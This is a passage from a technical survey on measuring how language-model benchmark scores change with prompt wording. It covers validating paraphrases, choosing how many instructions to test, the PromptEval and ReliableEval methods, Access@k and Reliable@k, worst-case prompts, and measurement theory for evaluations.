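The researchers tested seven models, some general and some trained on clinical text. Performance varied substantially with the doctors' wording in all seven, especially the clinical ones. A hospital that picks a clinical model for its score on one expert-written prompt may therefore get worse results with its own staff's prompts. Wording also affected fairness. When the models predicted whether a patient would die, the performance gap between demographic groups varied across valid instructions, so a fairness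 audit that uses only one instruction could overstate or understate the gap.

Users' prompts can differ in how much they explain as well as in wording. The variance in scores across a set of these prompts shows how much results would vary for those users, but it doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

A language model can easily write hundreds of instructions. Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo do this in three ways, each starting from the benchmark's own instruction. In the first, the model rephrased the instruction. In the second, it described the task and then wrote new instructions for it. The third split the work into three separate requests and added examples of inputs and outputs.

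Format rules produce even more prompts. Habba and colleagues combined their 13 phrasings with six ways of labelling the options, seven separators, six option orders, and either zero or five worked examples. This gives 13 × 6 × 7 × 6 × 2 = 6,552 versions of each item. The rules make it easy to keep the meaning the same, but the versions contain only 13 wordings and differ mostly in format or option order. An evaluator who wants to measure phrasing variance should keep the other four features fixed.

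### Checking that a paraphrase keeps the task the same

Suppose the original instruction is "Name the rhetorical device in this sentence. Answer with one term." A valid paraphrase is "Which rhetorical device does this sentence use? Give a single term." The table shows rewordings an evaluator should reject.

| What has to stay the same | A rewording that changes it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "List the rhetorical devices in this sentence." | Allows several answers |
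| Required output | "Explain which rhetorical device this sentence uses." | Asks for an explanation |
| Difficulty | "Think step by step, then name the rhetorical device in one term." | Adds advice on how to reason |
| Hints | "Is the device in this sentence a metaphor, a simile or a hyperbole? Answer with one term." | Narrows the possible answers to three |

The correct answer also has to stay the same across instructions. "Does the treatment work?" and "Does the treatment fail?" ask for the same information but need opposite answers. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* cites a study by Yun and colleagues in which models contradicted themselves about identical clinical evidence depending on whether a question was framed positively or negatively. This is a serious failure, but an evaluator should report it separately from phrasing variance.

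At least two people should check each instruction independently. In Mizrahi and colleagues' study, one annotator checked the generated paraphrases and accepted 90% for LMENTRY and 84% for BIG-bench Hard. A second annotator checked 375 of the paraphrases and agreed with the first on 95% of those for LMENTRY and 92% of those for BIG-bench Hard.

The researchers then ranked the models with and without the invalid paraphrases. The two rankings were almost the same, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.95 to 0.99 depending on the benchmark and the summary score. These averages exclude one task whose marking script seemed to contain an error. The researchers concluded that evaluators may not need to check generated paraphrases by hand.

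That conclusion is reasonable for ranking models with around 200 instructions per task, but not with only a few. If 84% of generated paraphrases are valid, a random set of five has a 58% chance of including at least one invalid instruction. One invalid instruction can account for most of the variance. If a model scores 0.60 under each of four valid instructions and 0.30 under an invalid fifth, the standard deviation is 13 points, but it would be zero without the invalid instruction.

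An instruction can also contradict itself. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) tested nine open models with ten prompts not designed to raise or lower scores. One prompt sharply lowered accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks. It required the model to reply "with only a single letter", but also to end with a sentence stating the best answer. Taken literally, it also left no room for reasoning, which some of the other prompts encouraged. Checking what output the prompt required would have revealed the contradiction before any model ran.

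### Why one writer may be too few

Paraphrases generated by a single model may be too similar, because they all start from the same instruction and the model tends to reuse the same words and sentence patterns. If the tested model handles those patterns well, its scores will be high and steady across the set, but users who phrase their instructions in other ways may get different results.

Suppose instruction effects have a standard deviation of 5 points across all acceptable wordings, but 30% of that variance comes from features that every instruction in the set shares. The standard error of the average over *k* instructions is then

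$$5\sqrt{0.3+\frac{0.7}{k}}$$

With five instructions, the standard error of the mean score is 3.3 points, compared with 2.2 if the instructions' effects were independent. Even with thousands of instructions, it stays above 2.7. The set would also understate how much the model's scores vary across instructions, giving a standard deviation of about 4.2 points instead of 5.

Removing near-duplicate instructions helps. For a test of judge prompts, Maia Polo and colleagues generated 10,000 versions with ChatGPT and kept 100, deleting those too similar to others. A better safeguard is to collect instructions from several writers, including people, and compare the average scores on each writer's instructions. If the averages clearly differ, the choice of writer affects the result.

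### How precision grows with the number of instructions

If instructions are independent draws from the wordings of interest, the standard error of the average score is *σ*/√*k*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of scores across instructions and *k* is the number of instructions. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many instructions.

The standard deviation itself is harder to estimate. If the scores follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation, based on an estimate *s* from five instructions, is

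$$s\sqrt{\frac{4}{11.14}}\;\text{ to }\;s\sqrt{\frac{4}{0.484}} \;=\; 0.60\,s\;\text{ to }\;2.87\,s$$

The 4 is the number of instructions minus one. The numbers 11.14 and 0.484 cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of the chi-squared distribution, which describes how variance estimates scatter around the true value. The table shows the precision for different numbers of instructions when the estimated standard deviation is 5 points.

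| Instructions | Standard error of the average | 95% interval for the average | 95% interval for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | ± 6.2 | 3.0 to 14.4 |
| 10 | 1.6 | ± 3.6 | 3.4 to 9.1 |
| 20 | 1.1 | ± 2.3 | 3.8 to 7.3 |
| 50 | 0.7 | ± 1.4 | 4.2 to 6.2 |
| 100 | 0.5 | ± 1.0 | 4.4 to 5.8 |

Five instructions are enough to reveal a very large effect of wording, but too few to show which of two models' scores vary less across instructions on one task. If the two models' scores are independent, one model's standard deviation has to be about 3.1 times the other's before the difference is statistically significant.

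Averaging over many tasks gives a much more precise estimate of the typical standard deviation. With five instructions for each of 150 tasks, as in CIF-Bench, the margin of error would be about 6% either way if all the tasks were equally sensitive to wording. Sensitivity differs between tasks in practice, so the actual margin is wider. Averaging doesn't make the estimate for any single task more precise.

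The number of instructions needed also depends on which score the evaluator will publish. Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates, built from format rules like those of Sclar and colleagues. Within a single subject, the gap between the best and worst template averaged around 10 points for most models. When scores were averaged over all subjects, the gaps were fairly small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. A few templates may therefore be enough for an overall MMLU score, but not for a score in a single subject such as anatomy.

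An evaluator can also start with a few instructions and add more until the result is precise enough. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a guide to evaluating models on software engineering, recommends adding repeated runs in this way, stopping at a preset precision or when the money runs out. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) similarly starts with a batch of runs (64 in its tests) and uses their standard deviation to calculate how many are needed.

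The same approach works for instructions, but the first batch should not be tiny. If the estimated standard deviation is 5 points, measuring the average score to within 2 points with 95% confidence takes (1.96 × 5 / 2)², or about 24 instructions. If that estimate came from only five instructions, the number needed could be from 9 to about 200.

### Estimating a hundred templates from a partial grid

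Running every benchmark item with 100 templates takes 100 times as much computation as a normal run with one template. Maia Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval to estimate the score for each template from a small share of the template-item pairs. It requires a fixed set of templates, a set of items whose answers can be marked right or wrong, and a limit on how many pairs to run. It works better with a description of each template, such as its number of line breaks or an embedding.

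1. Pick a template that has had the fewest items so far, and pair it with one of the least-used items. Repeat until the budget runs out.
2. Fit a model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on how well the template works and how hard the item is.
3. Use that model to predict the missing marks.
4. Average the real marks and the predictions for each template, and read off the median and other percentiles of the resulting scores.

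The model in step 2 comes from educational testing, where it links students' abilities to the difficulty of questions:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_d)}}$$

Here *θ_i* is the quality of template *i* and *β_d* is the difficulty of item *d*. Suppose a template gets four of five items right, and the model predicts an average score of 0.62 on the other 95 items. The estimated score is (4 + 95 × 0.62) / 100, or about 0.63. The raw average of 0.80 would be too high because the five items happened to be easy.

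The method was tested on complete grids for MMLU, BIG-bench Hard and LMENTRY with most of the marks hidden. On MMLU, it accurately estimated score percentiles across 100 templates from as many answers as two ordinary runs produce, 98% fewer than the complete grid requires. For a single task, 200 answers, or about 1% of the grid, were usually enough to estimate the median, but the extreme percentiles needed more. Even the simplest version, which uses no descriptions of the templates, did much better than averaging the few marks available for each template.

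With 200 answers and 100 templates, each template gets only two items, so the estimates rely heavily on the descriptions. Simple features such as punctuation worked poorly on LMENTRY, where the templates differ in wording. The formula also assumes that a good template helps on every item, but Sadrieh found that different items often have different best templates. Before using PromptEval to estimate phrasing variance, an evaluator should run the full grid for one model and check that the estimate is close to the full-grid result.

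The method can also test a judge's instructions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it used about 2% of the full grid to estimate how four models' scores would vary across 100 judge prompts. In the full data, the models' ranking changed under 36% of these prompts.

### Estimating how many versions are enough

*ReliableEval* gives a procedure for choosing the number of prompt versions. It takes a large pool of equivalent prompts, a reference model, an acceptable error and an acceptable risk of exceeding that error. The paper suggests an error of 0.01 (one percentage point when estimating the average) and a risk of 10%.

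1. Run the reference model with many random versions of the benchmark's prompts, such as 100.
2. Draw many smaller subsets of these runs, and compare each subset's average and variance with those of the full 100.
3. Find the smallest subset size at which nearly all the differences are within the acceptable error.
4. Test every model with that number of random versions, and publish the distribution of its scores.

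The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B as the reference for tests of five models on MMLU, GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA. Its runs cost $420, while those for each of the other four models cost $60 to $100. The number of instruction versions needed differed between benchmarks and between models. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many as Llama-3.3-70B, so it could have served as a cheaper reference without setting the number too low for the larger model. However, the two models come from the same family, and a small model may be a worse guide to how many versions an unrelated model needs.

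An error limit of 0.01 is sensible for the average but far too loose for the variance. The published variances are all 0.0051 or lower, so an estimate of zero would always fall within that limit. An evaluator who wants to measure variance should set the limit on the standard deviation instead.

The procedure also draws its subsets from the same 100 runs it compares them with. At the highest published variance, the usual formula gives about 196 versions for an error of one point, but the procedure would give about 67, because a subset of 67 already contains most of the 100 runs. The procedure's estimate is reliable only when it is much smaller than the number of reference runs.

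The versions in these tests differed in option order and labels as well as wording, and the SimpleQA versions also differed in their items. The result is therefore the number of versions needed to average over all these changes, not just wording.

### Dividing a budget among items, instructions and reruns

Another way to save calls is to run a small pilot, estimate the variance components, and calculate the error of each affordable design. Take the invented components from earlier: 0.10 for items, 0.0004 for instructions, and 0.05 for item-by-instruction effects and noise. If the budget is *B* answers and the model answers every item under every instruction, the error is smallest when

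$$n=\sqrt{B\times\frac{0.10}{0.0004}} \qquad k=\frac{B}{n}$$

For 10,000 answers, this gives about 1,600 items and six instructions. Designs close to this one are almost as good, while extreme ones are much worse.

| Items | Instructions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.020 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.032 |

If only the average matters, the model doesn't need to answer every item under every instruction. With 10,000 items, the evaluator could use each of ten instructions on a different tenth of them. The standard error would be about 0.007, almost the same as with all 100,000 answers. This design measures phrasing variance poorly, though, because each instruction is tested on different items.

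Messing tested pilot-based planning on MMLU. A pilot with 30 items suggested spending the budget first on the remaining 170 items and then on extra prompts. Running each item three times under one prompt, for the same budget, gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. For the safety benchmark AILuminate, Messing compared the projected errors of 360 designs. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The largest design, with five prompts, three judges and eight runs, cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduced the error by only another 5%.

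A pilot with three or four instructions gives only a rough estimate of the instruction component, so the evaluator should also check whether the plan would change if that component were several times larger.

Researchers can test such methods without paying for new answers by using DOVE, Habba and colleagues' collection of more than 250 million answers from small open models to 7,800 multiple-choice items. Recreating it on rented computers would cost more than $25,000. A researcher can hide most of the answers, apply a method to the rest, and compare its estimate with the full result.

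In DOVE, OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag ranges from 1% to 99% across versions, but some of these versions always put the correct option in the same position. A model that favors one position could score close to 0% or 100% on them without understanding the questions, so DOVE's widest ranges are not evidence about wording.

### Fixing the instructions before seeing scores

An evaluator who chooses instructions after seeing the results can raise a score without changing the model. If scores across instructions have a standard deviation of 3 points and follow a bell curve, the best of ten instructions will be about 4.6 points above the average, and the best of 100 about 7.5 points above.

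Finding a favorable instruction also takes fairly little computation. For the OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues tried every paraphrase on ten items, the best 100 on ten more, and the best ten on the remaining items. With 175 paraphrases and 100 items, this takes 3,550 answers, compared with 17,500 for testing every paraphrase on every item. They found paraphrases that gave text-davinci-002 more than 90% accuracy on eight of ten LMENTRY tasks.

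Selecting the best of several model versions inflates scores in the same way. Messing cites Singh and colleagues, who found that 27 private versions of Llama 4 competed on Chatbot Arena before launch and that only the top score became public. Messing estimates that picking the best of 27 equally good versions would add 56 points to the rating if one judge model with one prompt decided the matches, but 32 if the ratings were averaged over three judges and five prompts.

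Removing an instruction can also bias results. After seeing how much the contradictory prompt lowered scores, Nalbandyan and colleagues excluded it from further analysis to avoid exaggerating the models' sensitivity. They had a good reason and disclosed the decision, but an exclusion rule written in advance would have been more convincing. An evaluator who discovers a faulty instruction late should publish the results with and without it.

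All the models in a comparison should also get the same instructions, so that the wording effects they share cancel out. If the goal is to find each model's best performance, the evaluator can tune the instruction separately for each one, but should allow every model the same number of attempts and measure the final scores on items not used for tuning.

### What to publish

Readers need enough detail to judge which wordings the result covers and to repeat the calculation. A report should include:

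- the users or applications that the instructions represent;
- the full text of every instruction, with its author and the date when the evaluator fixed the set;
- the method for checking the instructions, and the number rejected with the reasons;
- the model version, decoding settings, worked examples and grader, including any judge's prompt;
- the items used with each instruction and the number of reruns;
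- each model's score on each task under each instruction, with the mean, the standard deviation and an estimate of rerun noise;
- any instruction removed after testing began, and any tuning for particular models.

*Evaluation is All You Need* recommends prioritizing a model's stable performance over its peak. For a set of instructions, that means reporting the average score first and the highest score only as extra information.

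If a benchmark's makers publish every instruction, developers may train later models on them. Mizrahi and colleagues accept this as a reason to keep instructions private, although doing so makes scores harder to compare. The makers can reduce the problem by publishing some instructions and keeping the rest for future tests, while still reporting the score under every instruction.

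## What low and high variance say about reliability

A model with low phrasing variance gets about the same score under every instruction in the set. The variance depends on the items, the instructions and the grader as well as the model, so neither low nor high variance is enough to show whether the model is reliable.

A model that gives the same wrong answers under every instruction has a variance of zero. Scores near 0 or 1 leave little room for variation, and instructions that differ only by a comma hardly test the model. Scores can also be steady because the instruction has too little influence on the answers. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) cites studies in which models succeeded at a task even when the prompt was irrelevant or misleading. Such a model would look steady across paraphrases, but it might keep doing the same task when a user asked for a different one.

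High variance can come from one faulty paraphrase, a grader that rejects correct answers in an unexpected form, or a test with few items. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly warns that failing a single item doesn't establish that a model lacks the ability, because the failure may come from an unlucky generation, ambiguous wording or a parsing error.

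### Answer changes that cancel

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 items right under one instruction. Under a second instruction, 10 of its wrong answers turn right and 10 of its right answers turn wrong. The score is still 60%, so the variance across the two instructions is zero, although 20 marks have changed. If *g* is the number of items gained, *l* the number lost and *n* the total, then

$$\text{change in score}=\frac{g-l}{n}\qquad \text{share of items that changed}=\frac{g+l}{n}$$

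The phrasing variance depends only on the first quantity, and an evaluator who keeps only the scores cannot recover the second. Adding items to the benchmark lowers the variance but does not lower a user's chance of getting a different answer when the wording changes.

*Same Question, Different Answers* shows how often this happens with reworded questions. The researchers compared each model's result on the original question with its most common result over all the versions. GPT-4o scored 79.2% on MATH-500 either way, but its result changed between right and wrong on 9.7% of the problems, about half in each direction.

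The study found a 23.1% mismatch for Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, again with no change in accuracy. On this benchmark, the graders marked each response correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some mismatches may be switches between a wrong answer and no answer. On SimpleQA, which uses the same three marks, Qwen3 0.6B scored 0.0% both times but had mismatches on 9.1% of questions.

### Irrelevant text before the question

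Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found changes that cancelled out in newer models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They put about 10,000 tokens of random made-up words before the unchanged questions, using up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered every question 20 times without the extra text and twice after each of ten different random texts, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

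For each question, the researchers subtracted the model's success rate without the extra text from its average success rate with it. They summarized these changes with two measures. Instability is the average size of the changes, ignoring direction. If success rates on four questions change by +40, −40, 0 and 0 points, the average change is zero but the instability is 20 points. Worst-tail degradation is the average drop among the 10% of questions whose success rates fell the most. Random variation alone would put both measures above zero, so the researchers estimated its contribution from the answers without extra text and subtracted it.

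| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without extra text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 3.8% | −0.2 | 1.0 | 5.4 |

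GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro did not change, yet its success rate on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by about 20 points. Its low instability on Humanity's Last Exam is less impressive, because it already got almost everything wrong. Averages sometimes changed too, with Gemini's rising by 8.5 points.

Scores on most questions barely changed. The most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth of questions together accounted for 88.3% of the total change. These questions also differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so a benchmark's makers could not fix the problem by deleting a list of bad questions.

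Ratings of each question's ambiguity did not predict the changes. The model's uncertainty without the extra text modestly predicted the size of the changes but not their direction, as one would expect if answers are easiest to change when the model is nearly undecided between them. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4.

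These figures do not measure phrasing variance, since nobody reworded anything. They may also understate the instability one user would experience. The researchers averaged over the ten random texts before measuring instability, so if one text helped on a question and another hurt, those effects cancelled out too.

### Right once or right every time

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, propose measuring each question separately. They keep the instruction fixed, reword the question, and calculate the share of equivalent wordings that the model answers correctly. They call this share the question's accessibility, and the shares for all questions in a benchmark make up the model's accessibility profile. The same calculation works for a set of instructions.

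Two measures come from the profile. Access@*k* is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in *k* randomly chosen wordings, and Reliable@*k* is the chance that it succeeds in all of them. If *A_d* is the accessibility of item *d*, then

$$\text{Access@}k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-A_d)^k\right] \qquad \text{Reliable@}k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}A_d^{\,k}$$

In a hypothetical example, a broad model has a 60% chance of getting any item right, and the wording determines whether it does. A narrow model gets the same 60% of items right and the rest wrong, whatever the wording.

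| | Broad model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 60% | 60% |
| Access@5 | 99% | 60% |
| Reliable@5 | 8% | 60% |

If wording affects each item independently, the broad model's score on 1,000 items would have a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points across wordings, and the narrow model's standard deviation would be zero. Judged by these scores, the two models would look almost equally steady, although the broad model hardly ever answers the same question correctly five times in a row.

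A model's results can be plotted as a curve showing the share of items that reach each level of accessibility from 0 to 1. The area under this curve is the model's average. Faghih and colleagues also prove that if two models have the same average and their curves cross exactly once, the model whose curve is higher beyond the crossing does at least as well on Reliable@*k* for every *k*, and no better on Access@*k*. In the example, the broad model's curve is at 100% until 0.6 and then drops to zero, while the narrow model's stays at 60%, so they cross once.

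This is because, for the same average accessibility, items with middling values raise the chance of succeeding at least once and lower the chance of succeeding every time. Two items with accessibility 0.5 average 0.75 on Access@2 and 0.25 on Reliable@2, while two items with accessibility 0 and 1 average 0.5 on both. For *k* = 2, the two measures add up to twice the average accessibility, so if two models have the same average, the one that scores higher on Access@2 scores lower on Reliable@2 by the same amount.

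Faghih and colleagues estimate the measures by counting sets of wordings. If a model gets an item right under 8 of 10 wordings, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only successes, so its estimated Reliable@5 on that item is 22%. Every set of five contains at least one success, so its estimated Access@5 is 100%.

The tests covered more than 20 models and six benchmarks. Among 118 pairs of models whose averages were within two points of each other, Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the two models in opposite orders in 53%. Much of this follows arithmetically from the averages being nearly equal, and many of the gaps were tiny. The gaps on both measures exceeded two points in 11 pairs, and in eight of these both gaps were statistically significant. The largest reversal was on MMLU, where Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points ahead of Llama 3.1 8B on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5, with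 almost the same average.

The researchers also checked that these results were not just random variation between reruns. Four models answered questions from three benchmarks under seven wordings, five times per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, answers disagreed 17.2% of the time across wordings and 6.6% of the time across repeats of one wording. An evaluator who only reruns one prompt will therefore tend to overestimate how often a model succeeds every time and underestimate how often it can succeed at least once.

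A new version of a model can also improve on one measure and get worse on another. Turning on Qwen3 8B's reasoning mode raised its MMLU accuracy by 6.2 points, but the share of questions it got right under every wording fell by 4.4 points.

### Matching the statistic to the decision

Suppose one model scores 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% and 30% under five instructions, and another scores 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% and 90%. Their variances are identical. Variance doesn't show how high the scores are or whether the outliers are good or bad, so it cannot replace the average, the worst case or the best case.

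The average estimates how well a model will do in typical use, provided that the wordings resemble what users type. Access@*k* is mainly useful when someone can try again and can tell whether an answer is right, for example when a programmer has tests for the code. Reliable@*k* is the better measure if errors may go unnoticed or feed into later steps of an automated process.

The worst case matters most for people who cannot choose their wording or cannot tell a good wording from a bad one. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, measured it on requests like those people send to chatbots. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked and revised them. GPT-4 Turbo compared each tested model's reply with its own and estimated the chance that the tested model's reply was better. For each request, the researchers took the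 lowest, average and highest result across the original and its ten paraphrases, then averaged each of these over all requests.

| Model | Standard deviation | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 11.8 | 4.4 | 15.3 | 36.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 15.6 | 9.4 | 29.2 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 19.1 | 8.7 | 31.0 | 62.4 |

Of the seven models in the study, Gemma 2B had the lowest standard deviation and Gemma 7B the highest. Someone who chose Gemma 2B over Gemma 7B for its steadier scores would get a model with lower average, worst-case and best-case scores.

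Like the range, the worst case depends on how many wordings the evaluator tries. Llama 2 70B's worst result was 14.0 with five wordings and 9.4 with 11, and the last wording added still lowered it by about half a point. A published worst case should therefore include the number of wordings tried. Taking the lowest score also selects for unlucky replies and harsh verdicts from the judge.

No single way of writing would produce this result on every request, and the same is true of the worst scores in *The Wording Effect*. A company that has to choose one template for all its users should look instead at the lowest score that any single instruction produces on the whole task.

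Users cannot easily avoid bad wordings. Cao and colleagues found only weak agreement between models about which versions of a request worked best, with a Kendall's W of 0.24. The models also could not reliably identify good prompts. When the researchers showed Llama 2 70B its best and worst versions of a request, it picked the better one 58.9% of the time, and three other models did little better than chance.

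Combining a model's predictions across all the versions into one reply raised Llama 2 70B's worst result from 9.4 to 31.4, slightly above its previous average. The same method lowered Llama 2 13B's average from 24.0 to 17.3, and it takes several times as much computation.

### When one success is enough

The best case is relevant if the evaluator wants to know whether a model has an ability. A model that solves a hard problem under one wording can solve it, even if it fails under nine others. This argument is strong for a long proof or a working program, which a model would not produce by accident, but weak for multiple-choice questions. With four options and ten wordings, a model that guessed independently each time would get 94% of the questions right at least once.

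*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) deals with lucky guesses by counting a problem as within a model's ability only if the model's chance of solving it is above a set minimum. An evaluator can apply the same idea by rerunning the successful wording several times.

*Same Question, Different Answers* interprets success on at least one paraphrase as a sign of knowledge that the model has but doesn't always retrieve. To test whether models could use this knowledge, the researchers had them write their own paraphrases of SimpleQA questions before answering. Six of seven models gave more correct answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often. Some of the apparent gain in knowledge may just be more guessing.

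Researchers also disagree about whether an occasional success should count as a capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires a capability to be robust to small changes in wording. It calls an ability "latent" if prompting can bring it out, and distinguishes this from an ability that is absent until further training. By this definition, a high best score and a low average score across instructions would show a latent ability.

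### What a score is evidence of

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should settle such questions before interpreting a score. They point out that a score is an inference about a model's capability, and this inference needs a theory of what capability is and how it produces answers. Most evaluators use such a theory without stating it.

The usual model of reliability is classical test theory, which researchers developed for tests of people. It treats a score as a true level plus random error that averages to zero. Jo and Wilson argue that this doesn't fit language models, because wording shifts their answers systematically. They add this shift to the model as a third term, alongside the true level and random error.

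Benchmark scores show a model's true level only if the shifts caused by wording average out to zero over all the natural ways to phrase a question. A benchmark normally has one wording per question, and the same few people may have written all of them in the same style. The wording can then shift all the scores in the same direction, and adding more questions will not correct this. Paraphrases help to the extent that they resemble natural phrasings, but nobody knows the full range of natural phrasings.

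Whether the shift averages out depends partly on how the true level is defined. If the true level is the average over natural phrasings, the shift averages to zero by definition, and the evaluator has to find a representative sample of phrasings. If it is the best the model can do, unfavorable wordings hide the ability and the average is too low. The definition also determines whether a failure under an odd wording counts against the model or the test.

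Jo and Wilson show that the same answers can give different results under different measurement theories. They tested seven open models on eight tasks, using the paraphrases from Mizrahi and colleagues. Average accuracy and item response theory, which accounts for question difficulty, mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model had equal accuracy on two tasks and a lower ability estimate on the one with easier questions.

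They also compared two theories that estimate separate skills. In one, poor results at recommending movies lower the estimate of a model's social reasoning. The other adds a skill called world knowledge, which can account for some of the same errors, and gives markedly higher estimates of social reasoning.

Jo and Wilson recommend publishing an evaluation card with each result. On the card, the evaluator explains what a higher score means, which skills the tasks involve, and which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed. The evaluator also reports whether other plausible theories lead to the same conclusion.

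Jo and Wilson consider two objections. Some developers use benchmarks only as quick tools for improving models, and a simple average is good enough for that. Others care mainly about whether a score predicts failures or user satisfaction after release. Jo and Wilson accept both uses but reply that people often reuse such scores as evidence of general progress, where hidden assumptions can mislead. The second objection still has some force, because their experiment shows that theories can disagree but doesn't test whether any of them predicts a model's later performance better than a simple average.

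### Questions about opinions

An evaluator can assume that an exam question has a correct answer and that the model either tends to find it or doesn't, but can't assume this for an opinion question. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of question in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The objective questions came from MMLU, ARC and a test of cultural knowledge. The opinion questions came from the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey.

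The researchers changed each prompt in seven ways and measured consistency, the share of versions that received the most common answer. Consistency averaged 0.849 for objective questions and 0.787 for opinion questions.

| Change to the prompt | Objective questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Format | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
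| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Rewording explains little of the difference in consistency between opinion and objective questions. Paraphrasing lowered consistency by five points more on opinion questions than on objective ones, and substituting synonyms by less than one point more. Reordering the options produced the largest gap. Some of that gap may come from how the researchers matched answers across orders, because they tracked the correct option as it moved, and opinion questions have no correct option.

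Kamal and colleagues conclude that one answer to a political or value question is not evidence of a stable belief unless the answer stays the same when the prompt changes. If a model gives different answers about homeostasis, the test is a noisy measure of something definite, namely whether the model knows the term. But if it agrees with a political statement under one wording and disagrees under another, there may be no settled opinion to measure. Averaging over more wordings would give a more precise number without showing that the number describes a trait.

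A consistent answer doesn't prove that a model holds a belief, since the model could have learned a standard reply to a familiar survey question. An evaluator would also need to check whether the stated opinion affects what the model does in other tasks.

*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports a related pattern in text labelling for social science. Labels varied across equivalent prompts mainly in interpretive tasks, where the label depends on how the reader understands a category, and less in factual tasks.

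### People are sensitive to wording too

Survey researchers have known for decades that people can give different answers to equivalent questions. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites a 1981 book by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser on this effect. If people with real opinions also shift their answers, some instability in a model's answers doesn't prove that the model has no stable tendency. The effect also raises the question of how steady a model should be before its sensitivity counts as a defect.

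Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and five open models the same changed instructions for rating how offensive a text is and for naming the emotion in it. Ten people labelled each text under each version of the instruction, and each person saw only one version per task. The models answered 100 times per version. The researchers measured how far the distribution of answers moved from the one under the original instruction, on a scale where 0 means no change.

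The average distance was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. Distributions based on ten answers differ a lot by chance, so the higher average doesn't mean that people were more sensitive. The variation in distance between instructions is more informative. Its standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, so the specific change to the instruction mattered much more for models.

People's answers differed significantly from those under the original instruction for five of nine changes in the offensiveness task and three of nine in the emotion task. New sets of labels had some of the largest effects on both people and models. Li, Papay and Klinger conclude that typing errors and reversed labels affect people less than models, but reversing the labels still significantly changed people's offensiveness ratings, and misspelled labels changed their choice of emotion. Since different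 people saw different versions, some of these differences may come from the people rather than the instructions.

Few of the changes were strict paraphrases. New labels change the permitted answers, and asking for a confidence score adds to the task. Changing a conjunction came closest to a plain rewording, and it had no significant effect on people and only a small effect on the models. The study is therefore better evidence about the effects of answer options than about the effects of phrasing.

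*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested paraphrases more directly, to set a standard for models that act as graders. Ten professional annotators rated 650 examples using the same reworded prompts as the models. The researchers put the human standard at a kappa of 0.80, with a change of 0.07 from rewording. Kappa measures agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They also cite an earlier study in which paraphrased guidelines reduced agreement between people from 0.81 to 0.72. By this standard, a model grader whose ratings change slightly with wording is no worse than human graders.

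Some sensitivity to instruction wording may reflect ambiguity in the items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared texts on which three human coders agreed with texts on which they disagreed. Models' labels often varied more across prompts on the disputed texts, though the pattern differed between models and sometimes reversed. An evaluator might reasonably treat variation on such texts as information about the texts themselves. Zhang and colleagues found no link between prompt sensitivity and ambiguity in their exam questions, so this explanation doesn't extend to every task.

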